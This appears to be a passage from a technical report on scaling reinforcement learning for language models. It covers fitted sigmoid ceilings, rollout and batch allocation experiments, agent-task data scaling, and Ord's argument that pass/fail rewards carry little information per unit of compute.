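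Most other choices mainly changed efficiency. They include how the loss averages over tokens, how it scales the advantages, and whether training drops problems the model has already mastered. The system for running generation and training side by side also greatly affected speed. In the default set-up, the generators finish a whole batch before the trainers use it. PipelineRL instead sends new parameters to the generators as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of a rollout, which leaves fewer chips idle. Khatri and colleagues list PipelineRL under efficiency in their conference slides, but in an appendix to the study they describe it as shifting the ceiling too. The measured difference in ceiling was slight.

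It is useful to distinguish effects on the ceiling from effects on efficiency, even if some choices affect both. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) proposes that training data, checker quality and context length can change the ceiling, while loss design and numerical precision more directly affect efficiency. This proposal disagrees with the tests on the baseline but fits the results for the full recipe. The primer calls the equations "a reading device rather than a universal law", which seems right given how much a choice's effect depends on the starting method.

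### How a sigmoid can look like a straight line

A sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic compute axis around its midpoint. If q is the share of the gain achieved so far, the slope is (A − R_0) · B · q · (1 − q) for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At the midpoint q is one half, so q(1 − q) is a quarter. A tenfold increase is ln(10), or about 2.3, units of the natural logarithm, so the slope there is

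(A − R_0) · B · ln(10) / 4 per tenfold increase in compute.

In the invented example, this gives 0.31 × 2 × 2.303 / 4 = 0.357, or 36 points per tenfold increase. The whole curve rises by only 31 points, so it cannot keep that slope for a full tenfold increase. Over the tenfold range centered on the midpoint, the gain is 25 points. With a smaller B, the slope is gentler and the straight part of the curve is longer.

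The sigmoid's exponent can be used to compare ScaleRL with OpenAI's charts. A sigmoid with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% that passes through both ends of the o3 chart, which Ord reads as 26% and 88%, has an exponent of about 0.33. ScaleRL's exponent on mathematics is around 1.9, and its runs made most of their gain within a single tenfold increase in compute. The o1 chart alone gives an exponent of about 0.30, so the change of model between o1 and o3 does not explain the difference. OpenAI's climb may be several sigmoids joined end to end, or a single sigmoid stretched out by a wider range of problem difficulty. In either case, the ScaleRL results suggest that repeating one recipe on one set of problems would not have produced such a long climb.

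In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a sigmoid with a straight line. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200.

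After that, the math run stayed closer to its fitted straight line, while the run with added code levelled off and its line increasingly overestimated scores on several benchmarks and on average. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. On AIME 2024, the fitted lines rise by about 13 points per tenfold increase for the math run and 22 for the run with code. The run with code had the steeper line but flattened sooner, so a steep early slope does not indicate that the gains will last.

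In the same study, Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why both shapes fit. In their mathematical model, a language model selects a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL shifts probability toward strategies that work. This shift is slow when the language model rarely selects working strategies, because few rollouts earn a reward, and when it nearly always selects them, because few rollouts fail. It is fastest in between. They prove that over a limited range of compute, both a sigmoid and a straight line closely approximate the resulting curve. The proof assumes a single training problem and a language model that no longer improves at carrying out strategies. It does not predict where a real run will level off.

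### How much a fitted ceiling can be trusted

Researchers cannot determine a run's ceiling, A, if the run stops early. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the equation reduces to R_0 + (A − R_0)(C/C_mid)^B, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives almost the same curve as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. The two hypothetical runs below both start at 0.30 with B = 2.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.61, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 0.92, midpoint 14,142 |
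|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| 2,500 | 0.318 | 0.319 |
| 5,000 | 0.362 | 0.369 |
| 10,000 | 0.455 | 0.507 |
| 40,000 | 0.592 | 0.851 |

The two runs differ by less than a point at 5,000 GPU-hours, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could hide, but by 26 points at 40,000 GPU-hours. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, only the smallest models were trained long enough to determine the sigmoid.

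The fits to the Qwen runs show the same problem in real data. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the fitted ceiling is 100% for the math run, the highest value the procedure allowed, and 90.4% for the run with added code. Cheng and colleagues caution that neither number establishes a long-run limit. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ceiling for the run with added code is 48.5% when the curve is fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is fitted against training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the GPU-hours fit leaves room for nearly 12 more points and the training-steps fit for only 1.3, although both use the same test scores.

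*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the ScaleRL equation to the share of problems solved over a long run. It treats the fitted ceiling as an additional way to compare methods, not a substitute for long training runs, because the true ceiling is unknown.

Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to the model, tasks and recipe used to measure it. Scout's higher ceiling shows the effect of the model. Preparation before RL may also matter, and *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the ceiling as a function of how much the model has already trained on worked solutions. The effect of different training problems is a larger gap in the ScaleRL study. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) notes that the study used only one main dataset for mathematics and gave no guidance on choosing the base model. The article concludes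 that the curves are most useful for comparing methods on a given model and are far from the pretraining laws that relate loss to compute.

The 0.645 ceiling is solid evidence that an 8B model trained repeatedly on these mathematics problems with this recipe would gain little from another tenfold increase in compute, but it does not establish a limit on what RL can do for language models in general.

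### How the choice of score shapes the curve

The ceiling in these fits applies to a pass rate, and measuring the same progress differently can give a curve of a different shape. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) showed this at Google DeepMind in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, using small networks trained to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. Both games generate new levels automatically.

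The usual score, the average reward per game, depends on how the designers assigned points, and a new skill can raise it suddenly or hardly at all. The researchers instead computed Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Neither game has two players, so they gave every trained agent the same 1,024 levels and compared each pair of agents level by level. The agent with the higher score won the level, and a tie counted as half a win. They then calculated the ratings from the win rates using a standard statistical model.

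Straight lines were fitted to Elo results between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times the most compute used in the fit, the predictions were within 45 points of the best result in each game. Similar lines predicted average reward much less accurately. In Starpilot the line fitted the lower-compute data well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit the lower-compute data.

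Like the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, Elo has no upper limit. If an agent starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 241 points with each tenfold increase in compute, its win rate rises from 50% to 80%, 94% and 98%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the agent's Elo is a straight line, while its win rate is a sigmoid that follows the ScaleRL equation exactly, with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and B = 241/400, or 0.60.

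That equivalence applies when the pass rate is approaching 100%, so it does not explain the ScaleRL plateaus. The 8B model levelled off at a pass rate of around 65%, or odds of a little under 2 to 1, so its odds would level off too.

Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times beyond the range used to fit the Elo trend. The agents' ratings were about 80 points below the prediction in both games, which means an agent at the predicted rating would beat them 61% of the time. In Craftax, agents configured by the researchers' scaling rules gained about 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, little more than half the fitted rate. This may be the start of a plateau, or the scaling rules may have produced poor settings at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The run still set a Craftax record of 54.0%, up from 20.6%, though it used over 30 times as much game experience as the previous record.

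Craftax also broke the usual pattern for model size. A larger network led at one budget, a smaller one led at three times that budget, and the larger one led again at ten times. The researchers suspect that the agents were learning to enter a dungeon while forgetting how to fight, so they could reuse old capacity and did not need more. They argue that a single scaling law may therefore not hold for every RL environment. Elo also ranks agents only against the others in the comparison, so a rise of 200 points doesn't show whether a model can do a given job.

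### The evidence on agent tasks

Companies now often want to use RL to train agents that use software, browse the web or edit large bodies of code over many steps. Khatri and colleagues left such tasks to future work. The closest experiments from 2026 mostly vary the amount and variety of training data, so they provide more evidence about what sets the ceiling than about the returns to RL compute.

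He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on several kinds of agent task, including software engineering, web browsing and app use. They separated the number of tasks from the number of environments, the settings in which an agent works, such as code repositories or apps. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted it with power laws that level off at a floor. For an 8B model on software engineering, the fitted exponents imply that ten times as many environments would remove 59% of the loss above the floor, compared with 42% for ten times as many tasks and 21% for ten times as many rollouts on the same tasks.

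In their main math and code experiments, He and colleagues kept the amount of training almost constant while they added environments or tasks, so the gains came from variety rather than extra compute. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely helped. A company that trains on a small pool of environments could therefore see an early plateau and wrongly attribute it to RL itself. The sweeps covered only a 32-fold range, and the researchers put more weight on the ranking of the exponents than on their exact values.

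*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern. As the number of training environments grew from zero to nearly 2,000, the average score on four sets of agent tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score improved rapidly up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. More variety seems to raise the level that training can reach, but it also has diminishing returns.

*EdgeBench* (2026) also reports a sigmoid, for agents working on 134 long tasks. It plots scores against the time an agent spends interacting with a task, so this is evidence about using models, not about training them with RL. Averaged over many tasks, the best score so far follows a smooth S-shape in the logarithm of time, but progress on single tasks is irregular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. A smooth average can therefore come from many abrupt steps at different times, and it is of little use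 for predicting when a model will master a particular task.

Raw scores on open-ended agent tasks are also hard to compare across compute levels, because a point near the top may be worth more than one near the bottom. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo here too, and compares the gains from inference compute with those from repeated independent attempts. If an agent makes ten times as many attempts and keeps the best one, the larger batch contains the best attempt overall 10 times out of 11, which is odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points. An agent that gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in inference compute is therefore using it less efficiently than simple repetition would. RL training has no such natural baseline, so it is harder to say when a flattening training curve is disappointing.

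Direct tests on agent tasks are scarce, partly because they are expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple built environments that were suitable for RL because a program could check the task rewards. But they trained their 849 models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, because an RL run for every setting would have been "prohibitively expensive". Their formula predicted the results of larger runs far better when it included the variety of tools and data than when it included only the number of tasks. The formula has not been tested for RL.

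## Experiments on how many rollouts to draw and where to spend them

The ScaleRL curves show what happens when one recipe runs for longer. A developer with more compute can also change how the run spends it, by making more attempts at each problem, putting more problems in each batch or taking more update steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the choice as

C = B_p × n × M

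C is the total number of rollouts, B_p the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem, and M the number of update steps. The table shows two ways to split a budget of 1,048,576 rollouts.

| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per batch (B_p) | 32 | 32 |
| Rollouts per problem (n) | 8 | 512 |
| Rollouts per step | 256 | 16,384 |
| Update steps (M) | 4,096 | 64 |
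| Passes through a set of 6,000 problems | About 22 | About a third of one |

With small groups, the run updates the model 4,096 times and draws each new batch of rollouts from the latest version. With large groups, each update averages 64 times as many rollouts, but the run ends before covering most of the problems.

### The best group size rises with the budget, then stops

Cheng, Xie and colleagues used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to compare such splits. They used three base models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and varied n from 8 to 2,048 and B_p from 32 to 1,024. One training set had 6,000 easy problems, which the model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and the other had 5,000 hard problems, each of which it solved at most once in 16 attempts. For each n, they fitted a sigmoid to the score on held-out problems, then noted which n gave the highest curve at each budget.

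Runs with small groups improved quickly and levelled off early, while runs with larger groups started slowly and kept improving for longer. The best n therefore rose with the budget. On the easy set with 32 problems per batch, it stopped rising at 512, which still beat 2,048 at the largest budgets tested. Larger groups also worked better at higher budgets with PPO and CISPO, and with the other two base models, though the best n differed between models. Counting tokens instead of rollouts barely changed the results.

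A training curve can therefore flatten because the groups are too small, even though the model could learn more from the same problems. But larger groups cannot postpone the plateau indefinitely. When the researchers cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best n rose no higher than 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting, with scores on held-out problems falling as training continued.

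The number of problems per batch, B_p, mattered less than n. On the easy set, changing n moved the held-out score by up to 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for B_p. On the hard set, neither made much difference, with ranges of 3.1% for n and 2.2% for B_p.

### Why rare successes take so many attempts

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001), a group of n rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The model learns nothing about the problem from a group with no successes.

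| Rollouts in the group | Chance of a success, problem solved once in 1,000 attempts | Chance of a success, problem solved once in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 34% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 96% |
| 512 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, it needs 693 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A single success also gives only a noisy estimate of which changes to the model would help. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem this hard may need 10,000 or more rollouts for a stable update. On average, 10,000 rollouts would contain about 10 successes, with a standard deviation of about 3.

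Large groups do not find rare successes with fewer rollouts, though. If the model stays the same, 64 groups of 8 rollouts on a problem have the same 40% chance of containing a success as one group of 512. But small groups let the model update 64 times, and progress on other problems may make that problem easier.

That helps to explain a surprising result in the IsoCompute study, where the best n was smaller on the hard set than on the easy set and groups of 512 gave a lower final score. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that large groups waste rollouts on problems the model keeps failing, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where it sometimes succeeds.

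The best group size also depends on how success is measured. On easy problems, large groups mainly increased reliability, measured as the share of problems that the model solved in all four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly increased the share that it solved at least once in four attempts. On problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, training with groups of 256 rather than 64 helped the model solve more problems at least once but made it less reliable.

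In theory, when a model trains on a single problem with a fixed number of rollouts, more updates should work better than larger groups. Cheng, Xie and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that the remaining error after t updates is at most proportional to A/(n × t) + B/t, where n is the number of rollouts per update and A and B are constants. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts, while the second shrinks only with more updates. They think large groups work better in practice because problems interfere with one another. With groups of 8, some easy problems ended training with a pass rate near zero, although the model had originally solved them at least 30% of the time. Groups of 128 spread the gains more evenly for the same compute.

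They also tested whether large groups help by giving GRPO a more accurate average reward. In one run, they drew 256 rollouts per problem to calculate the average but updated the model on only 64 of them. That run did about as well as an ordinary run with groups of 64, and worse than one that trained on all 256. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from broader exploration. But training on 256 rollouts also averages out more of the noise in the update itself, and this test cannot separate that effect from the effect of exploration.

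### Making a problem learnable first

Chen and colleagues avoid some of the computation by raising p before RL begins. They took a competition problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct had failed in 4,096 attempts and trained the model to imitate 50 correct solutions written by a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Its success rate rose to 7 in 512, or about 1.4%. At that rate, only about 1 in 1,000 groups of 512 rollouts would contain no success. After 50 steps of RL with groups of that size, the model solved the problem 80% of the time. It later reached a similar rate on eight variants of the problem with changed parameters, so it had probably not just memorized the answer.

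CoScale-RL combines this preparation with larger groups for harder problems. In a test on 10 problems, using groups of 40 rollouts for easier problems and 160 for harder ones gave a better pass@16 than using groups of 80 for all, with the same total number of rollouts. Most of the difference came from two hard problems. In the main experiment, the method raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500's combinatorics and probability problems from 24.7% to 40.7%. The ScaleRL recipe, applied after imitation training with one solution per problem, reached 19.1%.

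The comparison shows how much the starting point matters for a weak model. It is less informative about frontier models, whose developers may have no stronger model to supply solutions, and it does not count the compute used to train QwQ-32B.

### ScaleRL's sweeps and the effect of batch size

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered. They varied it while keeping the batch at 768 rollouts, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems per batch. They varied the batch size in a separate sweep.

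| Rollouts per batch | Rollouts per problem | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8 | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 768 | 16 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 768 | 24 | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 768 | 32 | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| 512 | Batch-size sweep | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 | Batch-size sweep | 0.645 | 10,909 |

With the batch fixed, the ceilings show no trend as n rises, and most differences are within the study's margin of ±0.02. Raising the batch from 768 to 2,048 added 3.5 points to the ceiling but moved the midpoint more than four times further out. Scores on outside benchmarks, which the ceilings do not reflect, stopped improving early in the small-batch runs, even while scores on held-out problems from the training source kept rising.

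These results are compatible with the IsoCompute study's because the two experiments controlled batch size differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues kept 32 problems in the batch, so going from 8 to 512 rollouts per problem also enlarged the batch from 256 rollouts to 16,384. Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of rollouts fixed by using fewer problems as they increased the rollouts per problem. The IsoCompute result is therefore partly a batch-size effect, and ScaleRL's batch-size sweep supports this interpretation.

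The results also depend on the range of rollouts tested. ScaleRL stopped at 32 rollouts per problem, and its researchers suggested that clearer differences might appear with batches above 2,000. Using a fixed batch of 8,192 on the easy set, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that more problems per batch worked better in short runs, while more rollouts per problem worked better in long ones. The pattern on the hard set was irregular. The evidence below 32 rollouts per problem is mixed, since *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) varied the number from 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that the best number rose with the budget.

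Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, separate the noise in an update that comes from which problems are in the batch from the noise that comes from which rollouts the model samples for them. Adding problems reduces both kinds of noise, while adding rollouts to the same problems reduces only the second. At a fixed batch size, there is therefore little reason to expect a large gain from using fewer problems with more rollouts each, unless the problems are very hard or interfere with one another.

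Batch size also interacts with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at Tencent and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Training reached the target score on AIME after about 123,000 rollouts with batches of 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts, but needed 1.6 times as many with batches of 16,384. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 still cut training time by 29%, from 11.9 hours to 8.4, because the chips generate text faster when they work on more rollouts at once. When the team doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, training took 42% longer.

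Khatri and colleagues give a single learning rate for their RL runs, so some of the slow start of ScaleRL's large batch may come from that rate. Li and colleagues' results do not contradict the large batch's higher ceiling, because their runs cover a much earlier stage of training. ScaleRL's longest run used about 15 million rollouts (7,400 steps of 2,048 each), more than 100 times as many as Li and colleagues needed to reach their target.

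### When a learned value estimate saves rollouts

PPO reduces noise in another way. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partly finished rollout, so it can give different steps different amounts of credit. But the critic's errors can push updates in the wrong direction. A setting controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions instead of the final reward.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods at Scale AI in more than 1,200 training runs. Only 96 of these used language models. The rest trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum or running robot, where the researchers could measure the ideal update accurately. They approximate how closely an update from B rollouts points in the ideal direction by

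c / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 is perfect agreement. The noise scale ν measures random variation between rollouts, and c is the agreement that remains when the batch is so large that the noise has averaged out. When B is far below ν, quadrupling the batch doubles the agreement. When B is far above ν, a larger batch adds almost nothing.

In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts, PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO 0.29. With 10,000, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO 0.91. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,100 rollouts because a larger batch can remove GRPO's noise but not the bias from PPO's critic.

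The language-model runs roughly followed this pattern. On agent tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. At 2,048 rollouts the methods tied, but GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. On short mathematics problems, GRPO had caught up with PPO by a batch of 1,024.

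Critics help over a wider range of batch sizes when tasks are longer. When the pendulum task grew from 5 actions to 200, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic rose from 4 to 65,536. A single reward at the end of a long rollout gives little indication of which actions earned it, so the noise is greater. Companies that train agents on long tasks may therefore find critics useful at batch sizes where critics no longer help with mathematics. The direct evidence is limited, however, because the terminal experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model and one training run per setting.

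### Spending rollouts on the right problems

All these comparisons give every problem in the batch the same number of rollouts, but extra rollouts help more on some problems than on others. Drawing eight rollouts instead of seven raises the chance of at least one success by p × (1 − p)^7, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds. This gain is largest at p = 1/8, where it is 4.9 percentage points. It is 0.4 points at p = 0.5 and 0.1 points at p = 0.001. The gain is small for very easy problems because the first seven rollouts almost certainly include a success, and for very hard ones because the eighth will probably fail too.

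*Give Up to Get More* (2026) similarly finds that, for a fixed budget, the best number of attempts first rises with difficulty and then falls. Giving harder problems more attempts is best only when the budget is large relative to their difficulty. The gain almost disappears if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, because on hard problems accepted wrong answers can then outnumber correct ones.

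Several training methods try to avoid uninformative groups:

- *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops drawing rollouts for a problem once the group looks certain to be all right or all wrong. It collects more mixed groups at about 22% lower cost.
- *TRACE* (2026) directs rollouts toward problems and partial solutions with mixed outcomes, which improved accuracy at the same budget in mathematics, question answering and function calling.
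- *DUET* (2026) chooses both which problems to attempt and how long each rollout may be. With half the tokens, it beat ordinary GRPO at full budget and ran 2.51 times as fast.

The method in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives extra rollouts to problems where another attempt is likely to reveal a success. At equal compute, it achieved higher pass@k than GRPO and about the same pass@1.

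### Dividing compute among model size, search, learning and feedback

A rollout count leaves out the compute used to update the model and score its answers. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fix the total FLOPs and divide them among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring answers. They also vary model size, since a larger model gets fewer rollouts and updates from the same total FLOPs.

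With a 3-billion-parameter model and rewards from simple rules, the highest training reward came when updates took about 72% of the compute. With a learned reward model that grades the reasoning, the best share was about 44%. Running that reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, takes up part of the budget, so the lower share does not mean that the model being trained needed less learning.

The best division also changed with the test. The setting with the most updates often had the highest accuracy on mathematics questions from outside tests, while a middle setting scored highest when a model graded the quality of the reasoning. The differences in accuracy are too small to be conclusive, because the best results for the five reward systems ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, with a standard error of about 2 points. Wilhelm and Kao also used only two rollouts per problem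 and trained small add-on modules instead of the whole model. They do not propose a division that is best in every case.

### How far better allocation can postpone diminishing returns

The reported savings can be converted into score gains using a log-linear curve that rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. That slope is close to those Ord read from OpenAI's charts.

| Change | Equivalent increase in compute | Gain at 15 points per tenfold |
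|---|---|---|
| Stopping decided groups early (*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*) | 1.28× | 1.6 points |
| Larger batches with a retuned learning rate (Li and colleagues) | 1.41× | 2.3 points |
| Choosing problems and rollout lengths (*DUET*) | 2.51× | 6.0 points |
| Adding a critic at a small batch size (Wei and colleagues) | 3.76× | 8.6 points |

The critic's advantage disappears at large batches. If the other three savings multiplied in full, they would be equivalent to a 4.5-fold increase in compute, or about 10 points. In practice they would overlap, because stopping decided groups and choosing better problems remove much of the same waste. Developers who already filter their problems, as Microsoft AI did for MAI-Thinking-1, also have part of the gain already. These savings therefore probably postpone diminishing returns by less than a tenfold increase in compute. They are also one-time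 savings that don't change the slope of the curve.

Unlike these savings, larger groups and batches can keep a run improving after a smaller setting has levelled off. The measured gain in ScaleRL's ceiling was 3.5 points, but the IsoCompute runs show that this approach also stops working once the model has learned what it can from a fixed set of problems. After that, a developer needs new problems, a better base model or worked solutions that help the model solve harder problems.

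## The argument from information per unit of compute

Better allocation wastes fewer rollouts, but an ordinary RL rollout still ends in a single right-or-wrong verdict, regardless of its length. Ord used this fact in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (September 2025) to make a general argument that RL is a far less efficient way to learn than pretraining. The essay, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative republished that October, compares how much information the two methods give a model for the same compute.

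### Counting the bits

In information theory, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about 10. In pretraining, the model receives the actual next token after every prediction. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to each of 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so each token provides about 16 bits. This drops to about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the preceding text to predict the next token. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of pretraining.

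In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per rollout. Ord notes that DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a May 2025 update used about 23,000. He takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining gives 3 bits per token, 30,000 times as much.

The gap is wider for agents. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens of input and output per task. Ord guesses that about 1 million of these would be output.

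| Type of training | Most information per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, after the early stage | 3 bits | |
| RL, rollouts of 1,000 tokens | 0.001 bits | 3,000× |
| RL, rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits | 30,000× |
| RL, rollouts of 23,000 tokens | 0.00004 bits | 69,000× |
| RL, rollouts of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 bits | 3,000,000× |

These ratios are per token. An RL token takes 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for a pretraining token, so the factor of 30,000 becomes 40,000 to 50,000 per FLOP.

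The figure of 3 bits overstates how much pretraining can teach the model, because some of those bits are noise that the model can never learn to predict. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is". If 2.5 of the 3 bits were noise, pretraining's advantage over 10,000-token rollouts would fall from a factor of 30,000 to a factor of 5,000.

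Ord also warns that the RL figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information it receives. The comparison still holds as long as pretraining retains more than the RL limit, which is 1 bit per million tokens for million-token rollouts. If pretraining taught GPT-4 less than that, then by Ord's rough figures (10¹³ tokens and 10¹² parameters) the finished model would hold less than 1 bit of real information per 100,000 parameters, which is very hard to believe.

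### A test with very small adapters

If RL supplies so few bits, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tests this prediction. LoRA freezes the model and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's own. The researchers ran RL on Llama-3.1-8B with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 rollouts per problem, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Training their smallest adapter, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. When the researchers trained models to imitate written examples, small adapters did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

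Thinking Machines Lab applied the same count to R1-Zero. The model's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, and the lab predicts that a small adapter could reproduce the result.

The experiment is consistent with the bit count but does not prove it, because a small adapter would also be enough if the model needed only a simple change, however much information the reward carried. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) wants to compress what RL adds to a model to a few kilobytes, but it first trains a teacher model with no limit on adjustable parameters, because RL with very few of them often gives worse results. The size of the final change is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to find it.

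### How the pass rate changes the count

A verdict carries a full bit only when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Patel therefore splits the calculation in two:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Ord's argument is mainly about the first factor, since long rollouts mean few samples. For the second, Patel uses the standard formula for the average information in a yes-or-no result. At pass rate p, a rollout gives

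−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, with 10,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, getting one bit of information takes 88 times as much compute as at 50%, so RL teaches a model least about the tasks it is worst at. About 87% of the average information per rollout comes from the one rollout in a thousand that succeeds, so a batch that contains a success produces a very different update from one that does not.

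The formula is symmetric, so a model that already passes 99.9% of the time also gets 0.011 bits per rollout. Ord points out that this is a problem for training very reliable systems, because developers need many rollouts to see the rare failures they want to remove.

Readers pointed out an error in Patel's comparison of RL with supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer. His charts show RL providing more information per sample when the pass rate is high, but seeing the correct answer must provide at least as much, because anyone who knows it can work out whether a guess was right. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the correct answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while learning whether one sampled guess is right provides 0.91.

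Patel also argues that most of training happens at low pass rates, on the grounds that every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute. Readers objected that scaling laws describe loss or error rates rather than pass rates. If each tenfold cut in the error rate takes the same compute, raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% takes as much as raising it from 0% to 90%, and the model spends much more of its training at pass rates where RL is informative.

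Developers can avoid much of this penalty by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Microsoft AI kept problems that its model solved in 5% to 80% of attempts. A rollout gives 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.72 at 80%, so every problem in that range yields at least a quarter of the maximum. Filtering uses rollouts too, and it only works if the developer has enough problems in the right range. Patel suggests ordering tasks so that they get harder as the model improves. Self-play has a similar effect, since a model playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time.

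Pretraining also affects how much information RL gets from each rollout. If a better base model raises the pass rate on a set of tasks from 0.1% to 10%, each rollout gives 41 times as much. Longer reasoning can raise the pass rate too, but each rollout then takes more compute. None of these measures removes Ord's original factor, because even at a 50% pass rate the model writes 10,000 tokens for one bit of information.

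### A constant handicap does not flatten the curve

Ord later estimated from benchmark charts that RL needs many more tenfold increases in compute than pretraining for the same gain, and wrote that this was consistent with RL's poor information efficiency. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, replied that if RL is less efficient by a constant factor, that cannot explain why each tenfold increase in compute yields a smaller gain.

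On a log-linear curve that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, being 30,000 times less compute-efficient lowers the score by 67 points at every budget but leaves the slope unchanged. The slope would be shallower only if RL's efficiency fell faster than pretraining's as training continued.

Jacob considered three ways this could happen. First, verdicts carry less information as accuracy approaches 100%, but pretraining has a similar problem as text becomes more predictable. Second, a model that overfits to its training tasks has less left to learn from them that helps on other tests, though more and better data would reduce the overfitting. Third, rollouts get longer, which is clearly a disadvantage for RL because harder tasks require more reasoning for the same single verdict.

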